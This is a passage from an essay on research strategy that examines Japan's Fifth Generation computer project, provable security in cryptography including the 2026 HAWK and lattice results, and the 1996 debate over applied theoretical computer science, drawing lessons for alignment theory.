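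Groups outside Japan ran full Prolog in parallel. &-Prolog, which researchers began at the University of Texas, achieved real speedups on machines whose processors shared one memory, and programmers didn't have to give up backtracking. ICOT wanted to use hundreds of processors in separate clusters, which is harder, so the Texas result doesn't prove that ICOT could have kept Prolog. But it does suggest that the size of the planned machine, rather than parallelism itself, forced much of the sacrifice. The planners had chosen logic programming because it seemed to suit both parallel hardware and knowledge applications. When the two conflicted, ICOT gave up a feature that was useful for the applications so that it could keep its plan for the machine.

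### Meeting the target while ordinary computers caught up

ICOT first built a workstation for an extended version of Prolog and wrote its whole operating system in that language. It then built five models of a "parallel inference machine" (PIM). The largest had up to 512 processors, according to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*. ICOT's leaflet *What is PIM?* gives a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second for each processor and about 250 million for the full machine. A reduction is the step in which the computer replaces a goal with the conditions of a matching rule, so it is roughly one inference. By this measure, ICOT reached its target range with about half the planned number of processors. However, the benchmark was the list-joining program used as a textbook example.

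The researchers also wrote experimental programs for chip design, genetics, language and legal reasoning. Their theorem prover used the machine's parallel processing to solve an open problem about quasigroups, which are algebraic structures whose multiplication tables contain each element exactly once in every row and column.

The speed target was a weaker test of the project than it looked, because it measured how fast a machine ran logic programs. A machine could score well even if nobody had a good reason to run such programs. To test the central hypothesis, the planners would have had to compare their approach with the best conventional one on a useful task.

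Researchers made something close to a comparison of the hardware only after the main project ended. In a two-year follow-on, Chikayama and others wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into the programming language C so that it can run on standard Unix computers. They also ran the single-processor part of KLIC on one of the parallel inference machines, without using the machine's special hardware features. On average, it was about as fast as the original KL1 system, which did use them.

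Chikayama had not expected this, and suspected several causes. The original system carried extra machinery for sharing memory between processors, which KLIC's single-processor version lacked. It also used a memory management scheme whose overhead outweighed its savings, and its pointers were twice as long, so less data fitted into fast memory. The special hardware did have some advantages. KLIC was much slower at pausing a task until its data arrived, although few applications did this often. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) found that when KLIC ran across several computers, its speed depended wholly on standard message-passing software, whereas the ICOT machines had a dedicated network. But a machine with instructions made for inference should at least have been clearly better at inference.

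Ordinary chips improved so fast that it was very hard for special hardware to stay ahead. Furukawa reported that the sequential speed of ICOT's own processors had quadrupled every three years, a rate that gives about a hundredfold increase in ten years. If commercial processors improved at a similar pace, a team that specified its hardware in 1981 would have to beat 1992 machines that nobody could picture when planning began. General progress has also overtaken other ambitious plans, including the machine-learning work that the British research agency ARIA cancelled in its Safeguarded AI programme.

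### What the evaluators concluded

In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign scientists to a closed workshop to judge the results. These guests knew the subject extremely well but were hardly independent. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the expected guests as leading researchers who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. Ten of them gave presentations, including Clark and Shapiro, whose languages had led to KL1. Japanese evaluators would then use the guests' comments in preparing the final official report.

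Most of the surviving evaluations are favorable. Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* called the research "superb" and ranked it with the best in the world. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* described the original plan as the most valuable part of the project and as relevant in 1992 as in 1982. That is high praise for the planning process, which drew on experts from across Japan and ideas from abroad, but it is a surprising claim about a ten-year-old computing plan.

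In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, wrote that he was "genuinely impressed" by the project's scientific achievements, and praised it for using a single language to design both machines and software. He also wrote that an economist would have to call it a "total failure", since its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. But he thought this was the wrong standard for basic research, whose benefits might take many more years to arrive and could then be enormous.

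Kazuhiro Fuchi, the head of ICOT's research centre, had made a similar argument from the start. In 1984 he told the magazine Creative Computing that nobody needs a national project for short-term benefits, because individual companies can achieve those. The defence is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the budget. MITI spent nearly half of the money on the stage that produced a complete prototype, which is a strange way to fund basic research unless the prototype could teach people something they couldn't learn more cheaply. More than thirty years later, concurrent logic languages are still a specialist interest.

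Bibel also praised the Japanese for keeping their long-range goals unchanged for so long, and he called it short-sighted to complain that ICOT had too few attractive applications to impress other computer scientists. But in the same report he asked whether general-purpose parallel machines might have served just as well as ICOT's special ones. Two years later, the KLIC results suggested that general-purpose machines would have served just as well for the work inside each processor.

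### The case for the project

The project left behind more than its machines. Körner and colleagues credit it with training a generation of Japanese researchers in computer architecture, parallelism and programming languages, areas in which Japan had little expertise. ICOT's researchers also designed two languages for constraint logic programming, in which the programmer states conditions that an answer must satisfy, such as a set of equations, and the system finds the answer. One was for understanding natural language and the other for non-linear equations.

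The project also alarmed foreign governments and companies into spending money of their own. The American MCC consortium, the European Computer-Industry Research Centre and the European Union's ESPRIT research programme all grew out of this reaction. The European centre later developed CHIP, an influential system for problems such as timetabling, in which each unknown can take only a limited number of values. Körner and colleagues think the project's most important effect may have been to speed up work elsewhere, including work on the parallel versions of Prolog that ICOT had not pursued.

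These benefits are real but weak evidence for choosing a formalism so early. Any well-funded project in parallel computing would have trained people, and the foreign groups were useful partly because they did not have to follow ICOT's plan. This fits Isenson's conclusion from American weapons research that a field needs several independent funders.

ICOT released its main software free of charge, and outside researchers began to build on KLIC. In *GLP* (2026), Shapiro presents a new concurrent logic programming language for AI. Shapiro also helped to inspire KL1, so this is a sign that the research tradition has survived, not that others have taken it up.

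### Lock-in by adoption and lock-in by plan

Arthur's model only partly fits the Fifth Generation project. In the model, many independent users make small choices, and the order in which they happen to arrive determines which technology dominates, without anyone deciding the outcome. MITI deliberately made one large choice when the technology had almost no users, and chance played little part.

The plan held the project to its choice because the processors, the operating system and the applications all depended on one language. Every program that ICOT wrote in KL1 made the language harder to replace, which is a form of increasing returns within a single organisation. Meanwhile, ordinary processors got faster and Unix spread. Arthur thought a similar pattern was the most common in practice. People adopt a technology for sound reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and equipment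 have adapted to it. His examples include FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Many users kept those technologies in place, whereas ICOT had mainly its own staff and partners.

Arthur's model describes what happened outside ICOT rather well, with the project as the losing technology. Chikayama listed the reasons people hadn't used the machines. The hardware was experimental, and its designers had paid too little attention to cost. No other high-level language ran on it, so users couldn't bring their existing software, and the operating system was unfamiliar. Unix and C had the advantages these machines lacked, largely because so many people already used them. A newcomer to ICOT's machines faced the same choice as the user who could get 107.5 from A or 10 from B.

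One remedy Arthur considered for such markets was to have a central authority pay people to explore promising but less popular technologies. MITI did more or less that. Its experience suggests that a subsidy meant to develop a neglected technology can create a new lock-in if the funder picks one version of the technology and builds everything on it.

No single buyer can reverse lock-in by adoption, and small subsidies don't help, but a funder can reverse lock-in by plan whenever it likes. ICOT's researchers needed only about two years to move their principal software to ordinary computers. The language and much of the software survived that change, but the special processors did not. If the researchers had written a portable version of KL1 in the late 1980s, they could have learned much earlier how little the special instructions were worth. Chikayama drew a related lesson from the machines.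 The team had built its methods of parallel execution so deeply into the system that trying new ones was very difficult, so it decided that the next system should be easy to modify, even if that made it somewhat slower.

Alignment theorists who choose a formalism for AI systems ten years away mostly risk being locked in by their own plans. Few people outside their field use their mathematics, so market lock-in is unlikely, and a theorem is easier to abandon than a 512-processor computer. But a programme that writes all its tools for one formalism and measures progress only by results within it could repeat ICOT's mistake. It would help if the funder had someone regularly try the same task by the most ordinary method available, and let the result change the formalism as well as the plan for the next stage.

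## Provable security in cryptography: theory built around a described attacker

Few people outside ICOT had any reason to test whether its planners were right, but people who want to read other people's messages regularly test cryptographers' work by attacking their ciphers. Since the 1980s, theorists have described these attackers mathematically. They state what an attacker can do and what would count as success, then try to prove that no such attacker can succeed unless some well-studied problem is much easier than mathematicians believe. The described attacker serves as a target application, since it determines which theorems are worth proving and what counts as failure.

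### A security definition as a game

A design that looks sensible may be safe only from the attacks its designer thought of, as Damgård pointed out in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*. For example, the engineers of the GSM mobile phone system added error-correcting bits before encrypting, which made the encryption much easier to break.

Damgård credits the alternative to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who published *Probabilistic Encryption* in 1984. Their definition amounts to a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the encryption system:

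1. The challenger generates a private key for decrypting and a public key for encrypting, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. If an attacker wins with probability 1/2 + ε, ε is the attacker's advantage. The system is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

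The definition is strict enough to rule out the simplest form of RSA encryption. In that form, the public key is a pair of numbers n and e, and a number x is encrypted as x^e mod n, the remainder when x^e is divided by n. Nobody knows a fast way to recover x from the result without the private key. But the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key, see which result matches, and win every time. Someone who expects a broker's message to be either "buy" or "sell" could do the same. To meet Goldwasser and Micali's definition, a system has to add randomness, so that the same message encrypts differently each time.

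Theorists can also give the attacker more powers. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may ask the challenger to decrypt anything except the ciphertext it is trying to break. Real attackers can have a limited form of this power. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early RSA standard by sending altered ciphertexts to a server and noting which ones it rejected as badly formatted.

### Turning an attacker into a solver

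Nobody can yet prove that inverting RSA or solving any other problem is hard in the way cryptographers need. They can instead prove a reduction, which turns any successful attacker into a program that solves the underlying problem.

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway gave a simple example in 1993. They treated a hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, as a "random oracle". This is an imaginary black box R that returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string for a repeated input. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends r^e mod n, along with m combined with R(r) so that anyone who knows R(r) can recover m. The receiver uses the private key to find r, then queries the oracle for R(r) and recovers m.

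Suppose an attacker wins the game with probability 1/2 + ε. A solver trying to invert RSA has a number y and needs the r for which r^e mod n = y. The solver gives the attacker y together with a random string, as if the pair were an encrypted message, and answers the attacker's oracle queries. Each time the attacker queries a number z, the solver checks whether z^e mod n = y. If it does, z is the r the solver needs.

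Until the attacker asks about r, the string R(r) is completely random and hides the message, so the attacker can only guess. If p is the probability that the attacker asks about r at some point, the chance of winning is at most

p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2.

An attacker with advantage ε must therefore ask about r with probability at least 2ε, and the solver inverts RSA at least that often. The solver does one extra check per question, so breaking this scheme is about as hard as inverting RSA, as long as the hash function behaves like a random oracle.

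### What a loose bound guarantees

Early theorems of this kind were asymptotic, meaning they showed that no efficient attacker succeeds once keys are long enough, without giving a length. Bellare and Rogaway wanted theorems that engineers could use, and Bellare called this approach "practice-oriented provable security". These theorems give the attacker's time limit, the number of questions the attacker may ask, and the size of the advantage that remains.

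In Damgård's general form, a reduction turns any attack that breaks the system in time T into a way to solve the underlying problem in time f(T). If the problem takes at least time B to solve, then f(T) must be at least B. A reduction is tight if f(T) is close to T, and loose if f(T) is much larger than T.

A small change to the example makes it loose. Suppose the designer replaces RSA with a problem whose solutions are hard to recognise, so the solver can no longer check the attacker's questions. The simplest proof has the solver pick one of the questions at random and hope that it is the right one. An attacker who asks 2^60 questions leaves the solver with one chance in 2^60, so the solver needs about 2^60 attempts, and f(T) = 2^60 × T. If the problem has 128-bit difficulty, meaning that it takes 2^128 steps, the proof guarantees only that

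T ≥ 2^128 / 2^60 = 2^68.

A thousand computers, each performing a trillion steps a second, would finish 2^68 steps in about three and a half days but would need about ten thousand trillion years for 2^128. To guarantee 128 bits of security with this proof, the designer would need a problem of 188-bit difficulty, and therefore longer keys and slower encryption. If f(T) were T², the designer would need a problem of 256-bit difficulty.

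None of this means that an attack taking 2^68 steps exists. The designer may simply not have found a better proof.

### Koblitz and Menezes's objections

The best-known critics of these proofs are the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who began a long series of papers on them in 2004. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they divide a security proof into a description of the system, a definition of the attacker, a set of assumptions and the proof itself, and collect cases in which each part failed. They think the word "proof" misleads the public by suggesting certainty, and prefer "argument".

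In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, the theorist Oded Goldreich (2006) objected angrily to the first paper's claim that the theorem-proof paradigm is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography. He found it "ridiculous" to have to answer this claim, and attributed it to philosophical flaws and misconceptions about 25 years of research. The two sides agree on more than the tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise, rule out whole classes of attack and can expose weak points in a design. Damgård, who is on Goldreich's side, agrees that "provable security" is a misleading name. They mostly disagree about how much a proof is worth once its limits are clear, and whether designers should aim for one from the start.

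A side-channel attack uses information that leaks from a device, such as how long a computation takes or what error the device reports. Koblitz and Menezes's longest example is TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's method of combining encryption with authentication was secure, but his proof left out the padding that real messages contain. Two years later Brice Canvel and colleagues recovered parts of messages by sending altered copies and timing the receiver's responses to work out whether it had rejected them for bad padding or for a bad authentication tag.

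Designers changed the protocol in 2006, and in 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure against attackers who cannot tell why a message was rejected. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan told the reasons apart by measuring a tiny timing difference.

Damgård answers that every proof needs some model of the attacker, and that theorists can include physical leaks in it. Koblitz and Menezes doubt this. They point out that theorists who model leaks typically assume that at most a certain share of the key escapes, say half, and no engineer can promise that about a real device. But the 2011 proof stated the assumption that the 2013 attack violated, so engineers could see what they had to fix.

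Koblitz and Menezes argue that a security proof with a loose bound can be meaningless at practical key sizes, and that the problem gets worse when a system has many users. An attacker with a one in 2^40 chance of breaking into any one account has roughly a one in a thousand chance of breaking into at least one of 2^30 accounts. This increase in risk may not show up in a proof for a single user.

Damgård replies that even a loose reduction rules out shortcuts. Bleichenbacher got around RSA through a flaw in the message format, without inverting it. If the standard had come with any reasonable reduction to RSA, his attack would also have been a fast way to invert RSA, so it could have existed only if RSA itself was weak. This is a good argument for having a loose proof, since Bleichenbacher's attack needed only about a million messages, far less work than 2^68 steps. But a loose proof does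 not help an engineer choose a key length, and it does not rule out a shortcut that takes 2^70 steps.

In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of padding messages before RSA encryption, with a proof that it resisted chosen-ciphertext attacks. The industry adopted it. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other researchers soon found a different proof that works for RSA, though with a looser bound. Also in 2001, James Manger showed how to decrypt OAEP messages on systems that revealed, through timing or error messages, why they had rejected a ciphertext. The new proof did not address this attack.

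A proof can also be correct for a system that nobody uses. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, and each displays a six-digit number for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved this procedure secure, assuming that the devices compute the number from both coordinates of each point. Real devices used only the x-coordinates. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann attacked the procedure by setting the y-coordinates to zero in transit. The displayed numbers still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices had a key that the attacker knew.

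In 2012, Koblitz and Menezes disputed the usefulness of Bellare's correct security proof for HMAC, a common way of authenticating messages. They objected that the proof relied on an algorithm that must exist but that nobody knows how to construct. Such an algorithm exists for the hash function SHA-256, which has more possible inputs than outputs. At least two inputs must therefore share an output, and a very short program that prints them must exist, but nobody can write it because nobody knows two such inputs. A proof that allows such algorithms has to assume that the underlying problem is hard even for programs nobody can find, which the usual estimates of difficulty don't cover. The theorem is still true, but engineers can't safely use those estimates with it to choose a key length. This is a real defect by Damgård's own standard, that theorists should look for reductions from the weakest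 possible assumptions.

Koblitz and Menezes also complain that people complicate systems just to make a proof work. Damgård answers that the extra component may be what stops an attack nobody has thought of yet.

One of Koblitz and Menezes's own cases supports the same caution. Krawczyk redesigned a key agreement protocol and left out a check that the new proof didn't seem to need. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack, and without it the attack worked against some versions of the new protocol. A proof that doesn't use a step is a poor reason to remove it if nobody can tell whether the step is superfluous.

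Damgård concedes more about idealised assumptions, using essentially the encryption scheme from the example above. If R is a random oracle, the scheme meets a strict definition of security against an attacker who records all the traffic on a network, then breaks into computers one by one, choosing each target based on what the last one revealed. But Jesper Buus Nielsen showed that the scheme fails this definition when any actual function replaces R. The scheme looks natural, so theorists can't dismiss the result as a trick. Damgård concludes that a random-oracle proof is a useful sanity check, but that a proof without the oracle is much better.

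### HAWK: three failures in three places

Large quantum computers, if engineers can build them, could break most digital signatures in use today. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for additional signature schemes that would survive them. One candidate, HAWK, used lattices, regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its designers took a very simple lattice and disguised it. The disguised lattice is the public key, and the private key undoes the disguise.

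The first failure was in the assumption that HAWK's security originally rested on, the hardness of a problem its designers called omSVP. Roughly, the attacker sees many short vectors from a lattice and has to produce a new one. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that turns one short vector into another, so the attacker can easily produce a new one from one already seen. According to van Gent and Pulles (2025, *HAWK*), the designers then amended the problem to account for that symmetry.

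Koblitz and Menezes had warned that if designers can make this kind of repair, swapping a broken assumption for a slightly different one, other researchers have little reason to study either assumption. But Van Gent and Pulles did study HAWK's amended assumption, and they thought it sound because other easy symmetries of that sort probably didn't exist. They also proved that anyone who knew a less obvious symmetry of the lattice could roughly halve the number of security bits, though they did not know how to find one.

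The second failure was in a proof. The standard definition of a secure signature, which dates from 1984, does not rule out the following attack on an online lottery. Alice signs the winning number, and Bob then creates his own key under which her signature is also valid. Bob can now claim the prize without forging anything. Theorists later added definitions that exclude such attacks, and HAWK's specification claimed that the scheme met them.

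*Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, June 2026) refuted the claim with specially chosen public keys under which an all-zero signature is valid for practically any message. Dao traced the error to one case the published proofs had missed and three steps that treated an attacker's key as if an honest user had generated it. The attacks require the attacker to choose the key, so they don't help anyone forge an honest user's signature.

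Then, on 28 July, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the kind of symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had described. An attacker can recover it by finding a shortest vector in a lattice computed from the public key, and van Gent and Pulles's method then produces the private key. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the effect on the two main versions:

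| | Steps to recover a key, earlier estimate | Steps with the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

They also recovered a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version, in a few hours on one server. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack as halving HAWK's key strength, because designers would have to double the key size to restore the old security. The exponents in the table fell by less, 28 percent for HAWK-512 and 37 percent for HAWK-1024.

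This third failure was in the choice of parameters. The attack still takes exponential time, so undoing the disguise still gets rapidly harder as the lattice grows, but the estimate of how hard it is at a given size was wrong. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that longer keys would fix HAWK in theory but remove its efficiency, which was the reason for using it. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, agreed, saying "We went one step too far" in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack appeared on NIST's mailing list, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

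The weakness was not a complete surprise. Two months before the attack, a participant in a discussion of NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted the agency's view that understanding HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" would be a primary challenge. Van Gent thinks the earlier work was missing only one modest step. Mythos, working with a researcher who was not an expert on lattices, found that step in about 60 hours, and a human cryptographer reached similar results later the same week. The precise statement of what was missing probably helped them both.

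Ducas also said that, without the pressure of standardisation, the team could take the time to understand the ideas properly. The competition had given HAWK's designers a use, a test and a deadline, along with a reason to make the scheme as efficient as they thought they safely could. This worked very well for finding the weakness, but apparently made it hard to explore the underlying mathematics.

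### The lattice results of 30 November 2026

NIST's existing standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use lattices in a different way. They rely on the difficulty of recovering a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Their designers gave the equations a repeating algebraic structure to keep keys short. This structure has two parameters, the degree n, or the size of each structured block, and the rank k, roughly the number of blocks.

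On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, gives the running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows far more slowly with n than an exponential. As a simplified illustration, take an attack that costs n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise its cost from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas the cost of an attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

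The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who heard of the result before the paper came out, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After reading the paper, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the practical effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces this qualification.

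The qualification matters because ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, and the new attack remains computationally demanding as k grows. CIRG found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions, and that older attacks need much less computation but are still far from feasible. Ryan (2026) likewise concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

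The July attack on HAWK left the problem exponentially hard but showed that the proposed keys were too short. The November result did not break the keys, but it refuted the general assumption that the structured problems stay hard for quantum computers as n grows. Neither result exposed an error in a proof. The reductions that link ML-KEM and ML-DSA to the structured problem are still valid, but they provide less assurance if that problem gets easier.

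A purely asymptotic theory would have made the less urgent of the two results look more urgent. Bellare and Rogaway's insistence on concrete numbers explains why cryptographers could reject HAWK's proposed parameters within a day and keep ML-KEM. But numbers for the best attack known today don't show how long ML-KEM will remain secure. CIRG expects improvements to the new attack soon and wants more standards based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Lattices without the special structure already look like a stronger alternative, since other findings in the same release support them. CIRG also treats the result as separate from recent non-quantum attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

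The engineer Filippo Valsorda found some reassurance in the episode. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he reasoned that AI companies are evidently examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that this theoretical attack is the best they have found. The argument would be stronger if outsiders knew how hard the companies had tried. CIRG has asked them to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put in.

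### Finding the part that failed

A security theorem is an "if" statement. If engineers build the system as described, the attacker has only the stated powers, and the underlying problem is as hard as assumed, then the attacker fails. When an attack succeeds anyway, either one of those conditions is false or the proof has a gap, and researchers have a short list to check:

| Case | What failed | What survived |
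|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth pairing, 2018 | The description of the system | Lindell's theorem about whole points |
| TLS, 2013 | The definition of the attacker | The theorem for attackers who cannot tell why a message was rejected |
| HAWK, 2024 | The assumption (omSVP) | The scheme, after an amendment |
| HAWK, June 2026 | The proofs of extra properties | Protection against ordinary forgery |
| HAWK, July 2026 | The choice of parameters | The exponential difficulty of the problem |
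| Structured lattices, November 2026 | The assumption, as n grows | ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their present sizes |

ICOT's planners had no such list. When few people used their machines, the cause might have been the language, the hardware, the price or the lack of familiar software, and the plan did not help them tell which. Koblitz and Menezes's catalogue of failures is in a way the best evidence for the method they criticise, because they could nearly always say which part of a proof was at fault.

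Researchers can do this only with attacks they are allowed to see. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda inferred from the wording of the official advice that a common family of elliptic-curve systems is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Until someone publishes the details, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries overturn an assumption about those curves or only show that the usual keys are too short.

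## Theoretical computer science in 1996: a field argues over serving applications

Cryptographers such as Bellare and Rogaway chose to work on problems that engineers had. In 1996 a committee of computer scientists proposed that all of theoretical computer science move in that direction, and two prominent theorists replied that the advice endangered the field.

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time and memory they need. Its central open problem, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP) is also quick to solve (the class P).

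### The committee's report

In June 1995 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a workshop on the field's goals. The theorist Richard Karp then chaired a committee that wrote a report, *Theory of Computing: Goals and Directions*, also published as *Emerging Opportunities for Theoretical Computer Science*. Most people call it the Aho report because Alfred Aho comes first in its alphabetical list of names. The report's central thesis was that to prosper, theorists had to communicate better with the rest of computer science and other disciplines, and "increase our impact on key application areas". The theorist Lance Fortnow quotes it in *Karp v Wigderson 20 Years Later* (Computational Complexity, 2016).

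Fortnow adds that the report also stressed the importance of core research. Oded Goldreich, who opposed the report, remembers it as harsher. In a comment on Fortnow's post, he wrote that the committee wanted the field to do less pure research to make room for more technology transfer, and that the report gave a gloomy account of the field's past achievements and an alarming one of its future. Another commenter, whom Goldreich calls Russell, recalled the committee lamenting a lack of connections to practice while some of its own members were making them.

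The committee wanted something closer to grounding, or regular contact with people outside the theory, than to a target application. Its thesis didn't specify a use that would determine which theorems were worth proving, or a result that would count as failure, so a theorist who accepted the advice still had to find an application.

### Goldreich and Wigderson's reply

The committee's report dates from March and Goldreich and Avi Wigderson's reply from May, according to the reading list of ACM's *Strategic Directions in Computing Research Theory of Computing Working Group* (1996). Goldreich and Wigderson (1996), in *Theory of Computation*, called the main recommendations "extremely dangerous" and insisted that their field was a fundamental science, not an "engineering subcontractor".

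In a shorter version, Goldreich and Wigderson (1996) write that the field aims to understand computation wherever it occurs, in nature, in machines or in the imagination, and not only where it has an immediate use in engineering. They argue that theorists have been extremely successful by this standard and have also brought about enormous technological progress. They attribute this success to the quality of the researchers, their independence and the depth of their questions. To keep succeeding, they conclude, the field must attract equally good people and give them the same independence. Some of those people will choose to work on applications, as several leading theorists already had, but in their view this does not justify steering the whole discipline toward applications.

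The essay also tries to explain why so many theorists had come to think otherwise. Goldreich and Wigderson blame theorists' frustration. People had expected to understand efficient computation almost fully by then, but the questions turned out to be far harder. They also blame a lack of leaders willing to resist outside pressure. They propose a "great public relations offensive" aimed at funders, universities and the public, which they think will be easy because theory costs little compared with physics or biology.

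The essay's weakest step is inferring that theorists did well because they were free. It doesn't compare them with theorists who had less freedom, and a list of successes suffers from the selection effect that distorted Project Hindsight and TRACES. The point about recruitment is stronger, because a field that needs little except talented people has a lot to lose if they go elsewhere, and people who can prove deep theorems have other options.

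In *Two comments regarding Theory of Computation*, Goldreich and Wigderson later admitted that they had written under severe time pressure and that readers had misunderstood them. They had "neither the intention nor the ability" to direct others' research, and recommended that each scientist choose a direction based on their own understanding of the discipline. They also denied underestimating the work of turning a theoretical idea into a practical one, and objected to pressuring theorists to do it because it takes so much effort.

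In 2016 Goldreich described the dispute more narrowly, as one about proportions and about whether anyone should mandate applications. The two sides had also argued in person at the field's main conference in 1996, where someone proposed that people who implement an algorithm should get as much credit as those who invent it. Someone else replied that in that case the implementers should go first. Fortnow attributed the joke to Wigderson, and Goldreich attributed it to Juris Hartmanis.

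By September, eleven theorists, including David Johnson, a co-author of the Aho report, had written a compromise, *Strategic Directions for Research in Theory of Computing* (Condon, Fich et al., 1996). It defended core research free from "demands for immediate applicability" and also proposed "bridging" projects with other fields. The theorists also wanted their field to test a model's assumptions empirically when important conclusions depended on them.

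### How long theorems waited for a use

Both sides could point to good examples. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, for example that a payment is valid without showing who paid whom. Condon and colleagues trace such proofs to unfettered research on new notions of proof, which also produced the interactive proofs that later inspired AI safety by debate. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, but large-scale use came only in 2016, with the cryptocurrency Zcash. Goldwasser and Micali had just defined secure encryption, so they probably had some use in mind, though certainly not cryptocurrency.

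Russell's example is an algorithm that Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 as part of a proof about cryptography. They did not intend anyone to run it. Other theorists soon used it to study machine learning, and more than twenty years later researchers adapted it into a fast method for analysing signals.

Work on existing practical problems tended to reach users sooner. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply every shop from a few warehouses. Companies already did this with an older algorithm when Narendra Karmarkar published a new one in 1984. According to Condon and colleagues, practitioners mostly ignored it until Karmarkar produced results suggesting it was practical. By 1996 every major commercial package included algorithms of this type.

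| Result | Published | In use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | Zcash, 2016 | 31 years |
| Goldreich and Levin's algorithm | 1989 | Signal analysis, about 2012 | About 23 years |
| Public-key cryptography | 1976 | A multi-billion-dollar security industry by 1996 | At most 20 years |
| Karmarkar's algorithm | 1984 | All major commercial packages by 1996 | At most 12 years |

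Public-key cryptography is hard to classify. Condon and colleagues count it as theory that was ahead of technology, but its inventors, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, wanted to let strangers communicate privately.

Four successes can't show which kind of research is more productive, but they suggest a reason for the delays. Users were already waiting for an algorithm like Karmarkar's and needed only evidence that it was fast. The early zero-knowledge proofs were too cumbersome for most purposes until theorists made them much shorter, and few people needed them until cryptocurrencies put payments on public ledgers.

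Russell also described applied work that both used core theory and added to it. Michael Luby, for example, developed codes for sending video over unreliable networks, and in 1994 was publishing at the main theory conferences while already thinking about patents. Bellare and Rogaway's practical approach likewise gave theoretical cryptographers new models to study. Russell complained that both 1996 papers treated pure and applied theory as rivals and so missed this exchange between them.

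A deadline for results would have excluded some of these successes. In 1996 the field gained a prize, the Kanellakis Award, for theory with a demonstrable effect on practice. According to *Kanellakis Award* on comp.compilers, the rules for the 1998 award required the theoretical work to be no more than 25 years old. Even under that generous limit, the 1985 paper on zero-knowledge proofs would have become too old six years before Zcash appeared.

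### What became of the field

Neither side's fears came true. Fortnow reported in 2016 that the theory conferences still concentrated on theorems and that the field still attracted strong students, although it had not grown like other parts of computer science and companies employed few core theorists. So the field survived without redirecting itself, and it also survived a moderate amount of what Goldreich and Wigderson had warned against, including a National Science Foundation programme that paired theorists with applied researchers. Goldreich (2011), in *On the status of intellectual values in TOC*, did find some evidence of harm, because the reasons theorists gave for their work in conference papers suggested that they now attached less importance to intellectual values.

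People still disagree about how much theorists contributed to technology. Fortnow thought that theorists had played no major part in the growth of machine learning and that their papers rarely affected real-world computing. Wigderson replied in *The Relevance of TCS* (2016) that theory constantly contributed to technology, and listed many examples, including cryptography, privacy and machine learning. Readers argued over the machine learning example. The best evidence in theory's favour was boosting, a way to combine many weak predictors into a strong one, which first appeared at a theory conference in 1989.

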